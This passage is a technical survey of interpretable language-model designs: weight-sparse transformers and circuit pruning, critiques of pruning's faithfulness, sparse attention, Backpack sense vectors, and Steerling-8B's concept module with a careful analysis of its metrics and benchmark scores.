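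The bottleneck applies only to the feed-forward layers. Attention still reads the full residual stream, so information can move between tokens without passing through the 48 features. Placing the bottleneck before attention gave a similar loss but made the features less interpretable. The advantage over autoencoders was smaller on a task that depends mainly on attention, working out who received an object.

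### The operation is fixed, but the meaning is learned

Restrictions like these let people know reliably what a part cannot do. A head in the Dual-Stream Transformer cannot copy the output of a feed-forward layer, whatever the training data. If a feed-forward layer in the ParityTransformer reacts to a hidden trigger, the trigger must affect at least one of the 48 features the layer receives, and an inspector can list those features for any given token. The inspector still needs a text that contains the trigger, because the features active on other texts may not reveal it.

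The restrictions do not determine what a feature or channel means. Feature 5 has the same direction in every ParityTransformer of a given width, but it need not mean the same thing in any two of them. Even within one model, positive and negative scores for the same feature usually had unrelated meanings, so Mack and colleagues had to treat them as separate features. Researchers had to run the models on text to find the meanings, as they did with CRATE and Dragon Hatchling. Designs with human-labelled concepts avoid some of this work because the meanings are set before or during training.

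## Training with almost all weights set to zero

A hidden unit with a restricted role is still hard to trace if it has thousands of connections. In an ordinary Transformer of width 2,048, each hidden neuron reads from and writes to every number in the running vector. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, removed most of these connections by forcing up to 999 of every 1,000 weights to zero. The OpenAI team kept softmax attention and ordinary neurons, so nobody can analyse the model exactly from its weights. They wanted instead to be able to draw the few units and connections behind a particular behaviour.

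The features of a sparse autoencoder are rarely active, but each may still interact with many others. *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* explains that setting most weights to zero is a straightforward way to keep these interactions few.

### Keeping only the largest weights

The network follows the design of GPT-2, usually with eight layers, and learns from Python code that other language models generated. At each training step, the optimiser adjusts all the weights as usual. The procedure then keeps only the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero.

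Suppose a matrix has the weights 0.9, −0.5, 0.1 and 0.05, and training keeps only the two largest in absolute value and sets the others to zero. If the next update then raises the third weight from 0 to 0.6, it replaces the second, which becomes zero. Training therefore determines which connections exist as well as how strong they are.

The model starts dense, and the number of nonzero weights falls steadily over the first half of training (the first 80 percent for the largest and sparsest models). The learning rate rises as this number falls, and without that increase, removing weights gradually brought no benefit. In most models, each neuron also keeps at least four connections, which reduces the number of neurons that never become active. Activity is limited less strictly, with only the largest quarter of the values at each point in a layer passing through.

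The model keeps one dense component, a table that scores every possible next token based only on the current token, so that the sparse weights don't have to store common token pairs. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries, but each has an obvious meaning.

### Cutting out the circuit for one task

Even a sparse model has too many connections to read all at once, so the OpenAI team wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible continuations. In one, the model must follow a variable's name with either ".add" or "+=", depending on whether earlier code defined the variable as a set or a string.

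For each task, a pruning algorithm searches for the smallest circuit that can do it. Each node in a circuit is a neuron, a single entry in an attention head's query, key or value vector, or a place where a layer reads or writes one residual stream coordinate, which the researchers call a channel. Each edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes.

The algorithm gives each node a switch and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Switching a node off freezes it at its average value over the training text, so it no longer responds to the input. The algorithm then trains the switches to keep both the task loss and the number of active nodes low. Because a switch is either on or off, it has no useful gradient, so the algorithm uses the gradient of a smooth step instead. Finally, it chooses the smallest number of nodes that reaches a loss of 0.15, equivalent to a probability of about 86 percent for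 the right answer.

The circuits in a sparse model had about 16 times fewer edges than those in a dense model with the same loss on Python code. Counting edges somewhat favours sparse models, because if ten nodes feed ten others, a dense model has 100 edges between them, while a sparse one may have only a few. The researchers also switched off only the circuit and left the rest of the model running. Performance on the task collapsed, so the model needs the circuit's nodes.

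### A circuit that closes quotes

A Python string must close with the same type of quote that opened it, single or double. The circuit for choosing the correct closing quote has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

In the first feed-forward layer, one neuron detects opening quotes of either kind, and another is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. An attention head in layer 10 uses the first neuron's output as its key and the second's as its value. Its query is nearly constant, so at the end of the string the head attends to the opening quote and copies the second neuron's sign, which raises the score of the matching closing quote.

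This account fully explains how the circuit works, but it doesn't cover everything the circuit's parts do. The two neurons and the head's key and value entries have 41 connections to the rest of the network, of which the circuit uses only nine. Only some of the nodes respond to exactly one thing across all the training text. Still, 41 connections are few enough for a person to check, and the researchers are optimistic that one could understand this circuit without starting from a particular task.

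### A circuit that counts brackets

In another task, the model must decide whether to end a list with "]" or, if the list is inside another list, with "]]". A head in layer 2 has a value that is large at every opening bracket. Its query is almost zero, so softmax gives all tokens the same weight, and the head averages this value over the text so far. The model uses the average to measure nesting depth.

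A head in layer 4 turns the average into a yes-or-no decision. Its query grows with the measured depth, and its softmax includes a fixed number, called an attention sink, alongside the attention scores. If the depth is low, nearly all the weight goes to the sink and the head writes almost nothing. If the depth is high, the head writes a signal that raises the score of "]]".

An average is an unreliable way to count brackets, because it also depends on the length of the text. Suppose the value is 1 at an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the threshold is 0.15. After ten tokens, a flat list with one opening bracket has an average of 0.1 and a nested list with two has 0.2, so the circuit gets both right. After 40 tokens, the average for the nested list is 0.05, which is below the threshold, and the circuit wrongly predicts "]".

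The OpenAI team predicted this long-list mistake from the circuit and then found it in the full model. Dense models of similar ability made it too. The team also made the model close a flat list with "]]" by adding unmatched opening brackets in a comment before the list. These results are unusually strong for an interpretable design because the researchers used the circuit to predict errors on inputs that weren't used to find it.

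The bracket counter was also much harder to isolate than the quote circuit. The researchers removed redundant parts by hand and rescaled others to compensate. The counter's six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and parts left out of the description have another 1,217. The researchers doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without examples of the task.

They interpreted only one other circuit by hand, and only partly. It tracks whether a variable called "current" is a set or a string. One head copies the variable's name to the place where the code defines it, and a later head uses the name to find that place and copy the type. The team had chosen all three circuits because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. In more complex tasks, concepts were often spread over several nodes that also did other things.

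### What sparsity costs

If the total number of weights stays the same, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller but raises the loss. Widening the model can make the circuits smaller and also lower the loss. If the number of nonzero weights stays the same, a wider model has fewer connections per neuron and more possible places for those connections. More training data also lowers the loss, but it generally makes the circuits larger.

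Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Much of this inefficiency comes from the hardware. An Nvidia H100 processor can do about 989 trillion operations per second in the units that multiply solid blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion in its other units. Because a sparse model's nonzero weights are scattered irregularly, the processor has to either use the faster units and mostly multiply by zero, or use the slower ones. During training, the optimiser also has to calculate an adjustment for every weight, including those at zero, to determine which should become nonzero again.

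Better software could narrow the gap, and the researchers think they could also waste fewer neurons. But they argue that scattered weights can never be as efficient as dense ones, even on specially designed chips, because the chips need extra wiring to send each weight to the right place. They therefore don't expect anyone to train a frontier model this way.

The largest models that remained interpretable had tens of millions of nonzero weights. A year later, Barez and colleagues still describe going beyond this size as a challenge. Nobody knows whether the obstacle is mainly the compute needed for training or whether larger models do things that have no simple description.

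Limiting how many neurons are active takes much less compute than limiting how many weights are nonzero. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained five-layer models on TinyStories in which only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each feed-forward layer can be active at a time. A language model described each neuron and then used the description to predict which new passages would activate it. Its predictions were right 87 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for neurons in a dense model with the same loss and 50 percent for guessing. The sparse model needed feed-forward layers eight times as wide as the dense model's to reach that loss.

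These neurons are easier to describe, but each still reads from and writes to all 256 channels. Korznikov and colleagues extracted a separate circuit for each prompt, with a median of 12 neurons, whereas the quote circuit works for every example of its task.

### Using a sparse model to explain a dense one

Because dense models need much less compute, OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) proposes extracting sparse circuits from existing ones. The team's first attempt uses bridges, which translate between the internal vectors of a dense model and those of a sparse model trained to imitate it.

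A bridge precedes every attention and feed-forward layer. Its encoder converts the dense model's vector into the sparse model's, and its decoder does the reverse. Training rewards accurate conversion. It also rewards hybrids, which start in one model and switch to the other partway through, for making the same predictions as the dense model. Each hybrid switches only once, so training doesn't cover most possible mixtures of the two models.

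The researchers tried this on two four-layer models. They gave both models a string that opened with a double quote, then set the sparse model's quote-type channel to its value for a single quote. The bridge translated this into a change to the dense model's vector, which steeply raised that model's probability of a closing single quote. A similar experiment with the colon after "while True" had a weaker effect.

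So researchers can use a bridge to find a direction in the dense model that controls a behaviour. They can also find such directions with sparse autoencoders, and a bridge is a kind of autoencoder, with the sparse model's channels as its dictionary. Two successful edits don't establish that the dense model goes through the same steps as the sparse one.

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, work directly on the dense model's weights. They approximate each matrix by a product of two sparse ones,

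$$W\approx AB,$$

so that each column of $A$ and the matching row of $B$ form a unit that reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. They replaced all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices in GPT-2 small and then fine-tuned the nonzero values. The result had a loss of 3.44. A model they trained from scratch with OpenAI's method, with about the same number of nonzero weights, had a loss of 3.45.

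The factorised model needed 21 million tokens and the sparse one 2.9 billion, but the first figure excludes the text GPT-2 had already trained on. Only about 68 percent of the sparse model's weights were zero, far fewer than in OpenAI's sparsest models. The factorised model's circuits worked on all four tasks. Sparse training at this level gave poor circuits for two of them, since switching those circuits off did not make the model worse at the task.

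### Circuits that the full model may not use

In February 2026, Drori, a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program, published a replication of the OpenAI experiments with models trained on simple English stories. He measured circuit size in nodes instead of edges and mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits. The difference was clear on two tasks, choosing "he" or "she" to match a name and working out which of two people a pronoun refers to. On a third task, choosing between a question mark and a full stop, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one, and by less than on the other tasks.

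He then tested whether the circuits describe what the full model does. He used a nonsense version of the pronoun task, in which the right answer was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. No model would have learned this from stories, yet pruning found a circuit that gave the right answer with a probability of around 95 percent. Pruning can therefore assemble a circuit for a behaviour the model doesn't have, although this one needed about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the real task.

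Pruning also changed how some parts worked, so a person who read only the pruned circuit would have misunderstood what those parts did in the full model. One attention head there attended from the end of the sentence to the name. In the pruned model, the same head attended equally to every word, and the circuit still worked because the remaining value nodes responded almost only to names. Another node was positive for male names in the full model but negative for female names in the pruned one.

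Drori found the most serious problem when testing circuits on new kinds of sentences. In the two-person task, the pronoun had to match the gender of the first person mentioned, and the sentences used for pruning always contained one man and one woman. A circuit can succeed on these by using the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. The two rules give different answers when both people have the same gender.

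The full model gave the right answer to 81 percent of such sentences, so it cannot have relied on the second rule. Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different random starts, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right answer a probability close to zero on same-gender sentences. Pruning had often found the wrong rule, and which rule it found depended on the random start.

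Normalisation explains part of the problem. Removing nodes makes the final vector shorter, and the last normalisation layer then scales it back up, so a few weak contributions can look decisive. When Drori fixed the scaling at its value in the full model, the circuits became much larger. Their behaviour on same-gender sentences improved in a larger model but got worse in a smaller one.

Drori blames the pruning algorithm and concludes that his results are little evidence of whether sparse training itself is promising. His version may also be less reliable than OpenAI's. He set deleted nodes to zero instead of their average because this gave smaller circuits, but later thought that averages might have been more faithful. With averages, however, matching a pronoun to a name took about 100 nodes. OpenAI's bracket counter correctly predicted the full model's behaviour on new inputs, a kind of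 test that many of Drori's circuits failed. Most of the circuits behind the 16-fold figure have not been tested in this way.

A researcher who works on splitting networks' weights into components reported similar problems. If pruning always removes every node outside the circuit, the circuit can leave out important nodes because the effects of removing them happen to cancel out. The researcher suggested removing random subsets of the nodes outside the circuit instead, or subsets that an adversary chooses to do the most damage. A circuit that still works under all these removals is much less likely to depend on a coincidence. The adversary needs limits, such as having to make one choice for a whole batch of examples, or it can break even a correct circuit by exploiting noise. Nobody seems to have checked yet whether sparse models still have smaller circuits under this stricter test.

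Comparisons between circuits have similar weaknesses. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) compares dense and sparse models trained to choose the next step in simple logical proofs. A dense model and one with 75 percent of its weights at zero seemed to use much the same circuits when the researchers compared the ten most important attention heads. But many heads had equal scores, and the overlap fell sharply when the researchers broke these ties at random. When they compared groups of connections instead, the overlap was sometimes close to chance.

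### Explaining one weight at a time

Researchers can avoid pruning by studying what each nonzero weight does. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether a short rule can describe when a weight matters across all the kinds of text a model was trained on.

They set a single feed-forward weight to zero and recorded the passages where the model's predictions changed most. A language model read these passages and wrote up to 100 candidate rules as small Python functions, such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'". A good rule has to match the places where the weight matters and no others.

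Suppose that removing the weight at every position raises the loss by 0.0010. If restoring it only where the rule holds leaves an increase of 0.0001, those positions account for 90 percent of the effect. If restoring it only at the other positions leaves an increase of 0.0009, they account for 10 percent. The rule's score is the smaller of the first percentage and 100 minus the second, and here both are 90. To pass, a rule must score at least 75 percent and hold at no more than half of all positions. The second condition excludes rules that score well by covering almost every position.

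The researchers tested each rule on text they had not used to write it. In the strictest version of the test, the average score over ten new samples had to pass reliably. The table shows the share of nonzero weights that passed.

| Model | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse code model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse story model | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense story model | 9.0% | 1.5% |
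| Pythia-70M (dense) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Drori's two models allow the fairest comparison, since they have the same architecture and training text. Under the strict test, a weight in the sparse model was about six times as likely to have a reliable rule. This supports sparse training without relying on the pruning that Drori criticised. But 85 to 90 percent of the nonzero weights in the sparse models failed the test. Even among weights with a large effect on the loss, only about a quarter passed.

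The share also depends on which language model writes the rules. It varies by up to about 30 percentage points on the less strict measure, although the four models always ranked in the same order. Rules about nearby tokens can't express ideas such as "this phrase refers to a person", so some of the weights that failed may still have a clear role.

A rule that passes shows when a weight matters but not what it contributes. For example, one neuron in the code model responds to numbers. Each of its nine incoming weights had its own rule, and several of these rules were for numbers with one, two or three digits. These rules are more detailed than the label "detects numbers", but they do not explain what the model does with information about the number of digits.

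### Making attention sparse in existing models

Attention has another kind of connection, the one between two tokens in a text. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, removed most of these connections from models that had already been trained. Their method adds a gate to each pair of tokens:

$$y_i=\sum_j A_{ij}\,w_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad A_{ij}\in\{0,1\}.$$

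Here $w_{ij}$ is the usual softmax weight. The gate $A_{ij}$ opens with a probability that increases with the score $q_i^{\top}k_j$. Further training minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the loss below a chosen limit. The penalty on open gates rises when the loss is below the limit and falls when it is above.

In OLMo-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, only 0.44 percent of the connections stayed open. In GPT-2 it was 0.22 percent, which leaves fewer than ten connections per attention head in a text of 64 tokens. Draye and colleagues allowed loss to rise slightly, from 2.24 to 2.287 for OLMo and from 3.48 to 3.501 for GPT-2, and describe performance as preserved. OLMo's increase of about 2 percent is larger than most of the measured differences between bilinear layers and SwiGLU, though its scores on standard tests remained similar.

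The sparse models had much smaller circuits, with 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer attention heads and 5 to 97 times fewer connections between tokens across several tasks. When the task was to copy a letter from earlier in a text, accounting for 90 percent of the model's preference for the right answer took 61 heads in GPT-2 and 9 in the sparse version. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse model carried most of the influence of "large" on the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the original model.

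This works at a larger scale than sparse weights have reached, but it makes less of the model readable. The weights and feed-forward layers remain dense. An open gate shows that information moved from one token to another, but not what the information was. A closed gate blocks a token's value, but the token's score still counts in the softmax total and so still affects the other attention weights.

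## Writing each prediction as an explicit sum

Sparse weights and sparse attention make a network's internal computation easier to trace. Other designs leave most of the network opaque and change its last step, so that each possible next token's score is a sum of terms that people can name. This takes little new mathematics, because an ordinary Transformer's last step is already linear. It is much harder to ensure that each term's name describes it accurately and that the named terms account for most of the prediction.

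### Words with several fixed senses

An early example is the Backpack, the model with several fixed sense vectors for each word. Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Backpack Language Models*, used 16 per word, which the model learns during training. At position $i$ the model computes

$$o_i=\sum_{j\le i}\sum_{\ell=1}^{16}\alpha_{\ell ij}\,C(x_j)_\ell,$$

where $C(x_j)_\ell$ is sense $\ell$ of the word at position $j$. The weights $\alpha_{\ell ij}$ are never negative and depend on the whole text so far. The output matrix then turns $o_i$ into scores.

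One sense of the word "science" raises the scores of "fiction" and "literacy", another raises the scores of "replication" and "citation", and a third raises the score of "settled". Suppose the first sense adds 5 to the score of "fiction" when the sense has a weight of 1. With a weight of 0.6, it adds 3 in any text, because context can change only the weight.

An edit to a sense vector therefore has a predictable effect in every context. Hewitt and colleagues noticed that sense 10 of many profession words expressed a gender stereotype. For prompts such as "My CEO said that", they divided the probability of the likelier pronoun, "he" or "she", by the probability of the other. This ratio averaged 4.34. Setting sense 10 of the profession word to zero lowered it to 2.88, and choosing the best reduction for each profession lowered it to 2.16. An ordinary Transformer started at 7.02, and removing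 an estimated gender direction from its word embeddings lowered the ratio only to 6.72.

The largest Backpack, with 170 million parameters, had about the same perplexity on held-out web text (20.1) as a 124-million-parameter Transformer the size of GPT-2 small (20.2). The Backpack was better at predicting the last word of a passage (37.5 percent correct on LAMBADA, against 34.9) and worse at grammar (76.3 percent on BLiMP, against 81.9). Hewitt and colleagues did not train a 170-million-parameter Transformer, which would probably have had a lower loss than either model.

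The other 124 million parameters of the Backpack are a complete Transformer that computes the weights. The sum shows that a sense of "science" added 3 to the score of "fiction", but we have to interpret that Transformer to learn why the sense's weight was 0.6. Hewitt and colleagues also point out that with enough independent sense vectors, a sufficiently complex weighting network could treat them as arbitrary building blocks, which would undermine the meanings of the senses. They say that Backpacks are not inherently interpretable, and that they "believe no architecture is."

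They could not test larger models, and they warn that word fragments are hard to interpret as units. *Character-level Chinese Backpack Language Models* (2023) applies the same formula to Chinese characters.

### From concept bottlenecks to Steerling-8B

People learn what a Backpack's senses mean by inspecting them after training, whereas the designers of a concept bottleneck choose the meanings beforehand. Koh and co-workers introduced the idea for classifiers in 2020. For example, a network that identifies birds might first estimate named properties such as wing colour, then choose the species from those estimates alone.

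A strict bottleneck discards everything not on the list of concepts, which would severely harm text prediction. The company Guide Labs therefore gave Steerling-8B a side channel of the kind Gao and colleagues describe. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) calls Steerling-8B the largest publicly available language model that is interpretable by design.

Most of Steerling is a Transformer with 32 layers, softmax attention and SwiGLU. It is a diffusion model, which means that it learns to fill in masked tokens instead of always predicting the next one. It writes in blocks of 64 tokens, and each token can attend to its whole block and to everything before it. The new part is a concept module between the last layer and the output matrix. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, write the final vector $h$ at each position as

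$$h=\hat k+\hat u+\varepsilon,\qquad \hat k=\sum_i k_iK_i,\qquad \hat u=\sum_j u_jU_j.$$

Here $K_i$ is a learned vector for labelled concept $i$, and $k_i$, between zero and one, is the concept's activity at this token. $U_j$ and $u_j$ are the corresponding vectors and activities for unlabelled concepts, which the model learns on its own, and $\varepsilon$ is the remainder. There are 33,732 labelled and 101,196 unlabelled concepts, but the finished model uses only the 32 strongest labelled and 128 strongest unlabelled ones at each token.

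If $W_y$ is the row of the output matrix for token $y$, the score of $y$ splits in the same way:

$$\ell_y=W_y\cdot\hat k+W_y\cdot\hat u+W_y\cdot\varepsilon.$$

For example, if the concept "Mediterranean cuisine" has an activity of 0.8 and its vector has a dot product of 2.5 with the row for "olive", the concept adds 0.8 × 2.5 = 2 to the score of "olive".

### Where the labels come from

Madsen and colleagues had language models do nearly all the labelling, because a trillion tokens are too many to label by hand. Their pipeline, Atlas, started with 6.6 million documents, cut into 44 million chunks of a few sentences each. An open model, Mistral Small 3.1, wrote short tags for every chunk, producing about 14 million different tags. A clustering algorithm then sorted these into 80,000 groups, with the aim of putting tags such as "missing pet" and "missing dog" together. The language model rated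 how coherent each group was, and the researchers discarded about 17,000. The model named the remaining groups, and repeated merging of near-duplicates left a little over 33,000 concepts. The final list also includes about 130 labels for tone, demographic references and alignment-related content.

The researchers then trained a smaller model to assign these labels and ran it on about 11 billion chunks. Its labels scored an average of 2.94 on a scale from 1 (absent) to 5 (central to the text), where 3 means moderately present. The Mistral model that had written the tags and names also gave these scores, so they could be inflated, although people who rated small samples of text at earlier stages gave scores about 0.4 points higher.

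A study with human readers gives better evidence about the names. Nine people tried to name concepts after seeing only each concept's most characteristic words. They judged that the words formed a recognisable concept in 55 percent of their answers and were incoherent in 17 percent. Eight people then rated candidate names for 34 concepts without knowing where the names came from. Atlas's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, names written by other people 3.50, and the names of similar but different concepts 2.72 or less. Atlas's names are therefore as good as human ones, at least for these few concepts, but some of the groups behind them have no clear meaning.

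### Training the parts

The model is trained on four equally weighted losses. The first is the usual loss for predicting tokens, calculated from the sum of the three parts.

The concept loss compares the activities $k_i$ with the labels. A label only says that a concept occurs somewhere in a chunk, so the loss combines the activities at the chunk's masked tokens into a probability that the concept occurs at least once:

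$$1-\prod_t(1-k_{i,t}).$$

Activities of 0.5 at two tokens give a probability of 0.75.

The reconstruction loss trains the unlabelled concepts to match what is left of $h$ after subtracting the vectors of the concepts labelled as present. The independence loss penalises linear correlations between $\hat k$ and $\hat u$, so that the unlabelled concepts do not duplicate the labelled ones.

None of this stops the model from putting most of its information in the remainder. The researchers therefore apply dropout to the remainder, randomly setting some of its numbers to zero during training. This makes the remainder unreliable, so the model does better if it puts information into the concepts. The dropout rate is 10 percent in pretraining and 30 percent in a later phase called mid-training.

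Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, describe an earlier version of the design that had no remainder and passed only $\hat k+\hat u$ to the output matrix. They report that it learned almost as well as models without a concept module. Six months later, however, Madsen and colleagues found that training a 1.5-billion-parameter model without the remainder raised its loss considerably. Its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible continuation of a text, was about 31 percent, compared with 36 percent with the remainder.

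A memory-saving measure in the later design may explain the difference. It makes all the unlabelled vectors combinations of the same 256 directions, so $\hat u$ can reach only a small part of a space with thousands of dimensions. The remainder has to supply most of what lies outside that part.

This also weakens the researchers' argument that the module avoids superposition because every concept has its own vector. Steerling's final vector has 4,096 entries, so the 33,732 concept vectors cannot all be perpendicular. The 101,196 unlabelled vectors must overlap far more, because they have only 256 dimensions. Strengthening one concept therefore also moves the state along the directions of others.

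### An exact sum with any concepts at all

The remainder makes the sum exact, but for a trivial reason. By definition,

$$\varepsilon=h-\hat k-\hat u,$$

so the three parts add up to $h$ whatever the concepts are. If $h=(3,1)$ and the concepts contribute $(2,1)$, the remainder is $(1,0)$. If someone replaced the concepts with random vectors that contribute $(-5,4)$, the remainder would be $(8,-3)$ and the sum would be just as exact. One can write the final vector of any Transformer in this form by training a sparse autoencoder on it and adding back the autoencoder's error.

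So when Steerling generates text and nobody edits its concepts, deleting the concept module would leave every score unchanged. Changing a concept's activity affects the output only if the remainder keeps its old value, since recalculating the remainder would cancel the change. This makes Steerling a borderline case for Gao and colleagues' test of whether the interpretable parts lie on the path to the output. Steerling differs from a Transformer with an autoencoder attached because the losses and dropout shaped $h$ itself. The less the prediction relies on the remainder, the more the losses and dropout achieved.

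Madsen and colleagues measure this with the concept contribution,

$$\frac{|W_y\cdot\hat k|+|W_y\cdot\hat u|}{|W_y\cdot\hat k|+|W_y\cdot\hat u|+|W_y\cdot\varepsilon|},$$

averaged over predictions. It was 87.6 percent after mid-training and 89.3 percent in the version that follows instructions. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the announcement of the base model, also reports that removing the remainder had only a small effect on several standard tests. That is stronger evidence than the percentage, because it concerns what the model actually predicts.

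However, the percentage combines labelled and unlabelled concepts, and the researchers do not report a share for the labelled ones alone. Suppose the labelled concepts add 1 to a score, the unlabelled ones add 6 and the remainder subtracts 1. The concept contribution is then 87.5 percent, close to Steerling's figure, but the labelled concepts contribute 12.5 percent. Their true share could be much larger, or smaller. Since the reconstruction loss trains the unlabelled concepts to represent everything the labels miss, they may well contribute most of the prediction. Someone would have to work out their meanings after training, as with the features of a sparse autoencoder.

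Using absolute values also hides cancellation. With concept contributions of 10 and −9 and a remainder of 1, the measure attributes 95 percent to concepts, although the remainder supplies half of the total score of 2. The measure also counts any part that adds the same amount to every token's score, even though this doesn't change the softmax probabilities.

### When a concept contains more than its label

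Even the contribution of a labelled concept can be misleading if the concept carries information its label doesn't mention, a problem called concept leakage. In an example from Madsen and colleagues, a concept labelled "sports" also contains information about gender. Its activity might be 0.9 in texts about men's sports and 0.6 in texts about women's. The calculated contribution to each score would still be correct, but anyone who read only the label would misunderstand why the model made the prediction.

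Leakage arises because any useful information in the activities lowers the loss for predicting tokens, whether or not it fits the label. Koh and co-workers prevented this by training the later part of their classifier on the correct labels instead of predicted concepts. In Steerling, the sum always used the correct labels at the start of pretraining, and the share of the time it did so then fell to one half.

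A smaller experiment shows that this matters. The researchers projected each concept's vector onto the vocabulary and had a language model rate from 1 to 5 how well the top tokens matched the concept's label. The score rose to about 3.7 when half of the training steps continued to use correct labels, but stalled near 2.6 when that share fell to zero. The trained model predicted text equally well in both cases, so good prediction evidently does not require concepts to match their names. In Steerling itself, the share fell to zero during mid-training, because correct labels are not available when the model is in use. The score still rose slightly, from 3.73 to 3.77, so the vectors kept their meanings. However, this test examines only the vectors, and leakage can also occur in the activities.

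None of the researchers' four measures detects leakage directly. A model that gave every concept the same tiny probability would have about the same concept loss as theirs, 0.002, because each chunk is labelled with only about eight of the 33,732 concepts. Guide Labs' figure for detecting concepts is more informative. Given one case where a concept is present and one where it is absent, Steerling gives the first a higher activity 96.2 percent of the time. This shows that the activities contain what the labels describe, but they could also contain other information.

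### Five conditions for inherent interpretability

Madsen and colleagues include leakage in their definition of inherent interpretability, which has five conditions. The parts named in an explanation must belong to the computation that produces the output (nativeness). The explanation must correctly predict what happens when someone changes those parts (agreement), and training must have prepared the model for such changes (validity). The descriptions must accurately convey to people what the parts represent (interpretation). The parts must account for at least a chosen fraction of the prediction, with the rest reported (coverage).

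A model with leakage can meet the first three conditions and fail the fourth. The definition is useful because it separates these failures, but whoever applies it must choose the tolerated error and the required fraction. Almost any model would qualify if the required fraction were low enough.

Changing a concept's contribution to the final sum changes the score by exactly the same amount. For example, if a concept added 2 to the score of "olive", switching it off while keeping the remainder fixed lowers the score by 2. But Guide Labs steers the model by adding the concept's vector to the running vectors of several earlier layers, and the later layers then transform it in ways that the sum does not describe.

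Pretraining had not prepared the model for steering, so validity failed. About a third of the less common concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers added their vectors. They then included short phases of steering practice in mid-training. Afterwards, a language model rated the steered texts 1.25 out of 2 for how clearly they expressed the intended concept and 1.06 for quality. Asking for the concept in the prompt had scored 0.91 and 1.59 with the earlier model. Steering therefore expresses concepts more clearly than prompting does, but the quality of the text is considerably lower.

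*Interpretability without actionability* (2026), an independent study of the base model, tried to correct Steerling's errors by replacing its concept activities with chosen values. It also experimented on an ordinary model, and concluded that mechanistic methods cannot correct such errors. The paper describes all of Steerling's labelled concepts as medical, but only about 8 percent of Atlas's concepts fall under medicine, so the result may partly reflect a poor match between the concepts and the task.

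Madsen and colleagues claim inherent interpretability only for particular questions about an output, such as which concepts contributed to it. They write that it is "not a global claim about every neuron or attention head". The 32 layers that compute $h$ are as opaque as those of any other Transformer. If one of them reacts to a hidden trigger, the sum may show which concepts became active, but not what activated them.

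According to the later report, the system finds training passages that resemble the model's output but does not estimate which passages caused it. Guide Labs' earlier announcement made the stronger claim that the model can trace its output to the training data that "drove" it.

### Steerling's benchmark scores

Guide Labs trained Steerling on 1.2 trillion tokens, then on another 150 billion in mid-training. Guide Labs' summary *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), which has the same title as the technical report, compares Steerling with open models of similar size by their average scores on seven tests of common sense, knowledge, science and mathematics.

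| Model | Training compute relative to Steerling | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | about 2 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2 | 49.3 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2 | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4 | 67.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5 | 60.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | about 16 | 60.0 |

The six other models average 57.8, so Steerling is about 11 percent below them, which Guide Labs rounds to 10. That is a respectable result for a model trained on less compute. Guide Labs also says that Steerling outperforms models trained with comparable compute, which is true of LLaMA2 and DeepSeek but not of LLaDA. LLaDA is the most similar model in the table, also a diffusion model with eight billion parameters, and it scored ten points higher with about twice the compute. The gap was wider for the versions trained to follow instructions. On a partly different set of tests, Steerling averaged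 33.6, compared with 45.4 for five of the other models.

These differences do not measure how much the concept module lowers performance. The researchers attribute part of Steerling's weakness to other decisions. During pretraining they masked too many tokens, which lowered its scores on knowledge tests, and they used too little mathematics and code. Mid-training raised its accuracy on school mathematics problems from 14 to 44 percent. Measuring the module's effect would require an otherwise identical model without it, and no such model exists with eight billion parameters.

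### Whether the cost grows with size

Madsen and colleagues did make this comparison with smaller models. They trained next-token models and diffusion models, each with and without the concept module. For each of four compute budgets, they tried several model sizes and estimated the lowest loss that the budget could achieve. They then fitted the formula

$$L(C)=a\,C^{\alpha},$$

where $C$ is the training compute. The exponent $\alpha$ is negative, and the further it is below zero, the faster the loss falls.

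| Models | Exponent without module | Exponent with module |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token | −0.060 | −0.070 |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | −0.072 |

The researchers describe the module's effect as a small, fixed offset in the exponents and conclude that the cost does not grow with scale. But a fixed offset in an exponent is not a fixed cost. Dividing one fitted formula by the other gives

$$\frac{L_{\text{with}}}{L_{\text{without}}}=\frac{a_{\text{with}}}{a_{\text{without}}}\;C^{\,\alpha_{\text{with}}-\alpha_{\text{without}}},$$

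which changes with every increase in compute unless the exponents are equal. If the module had moved the exponents towards zero by the same small amount, the penalty would grow without limit.

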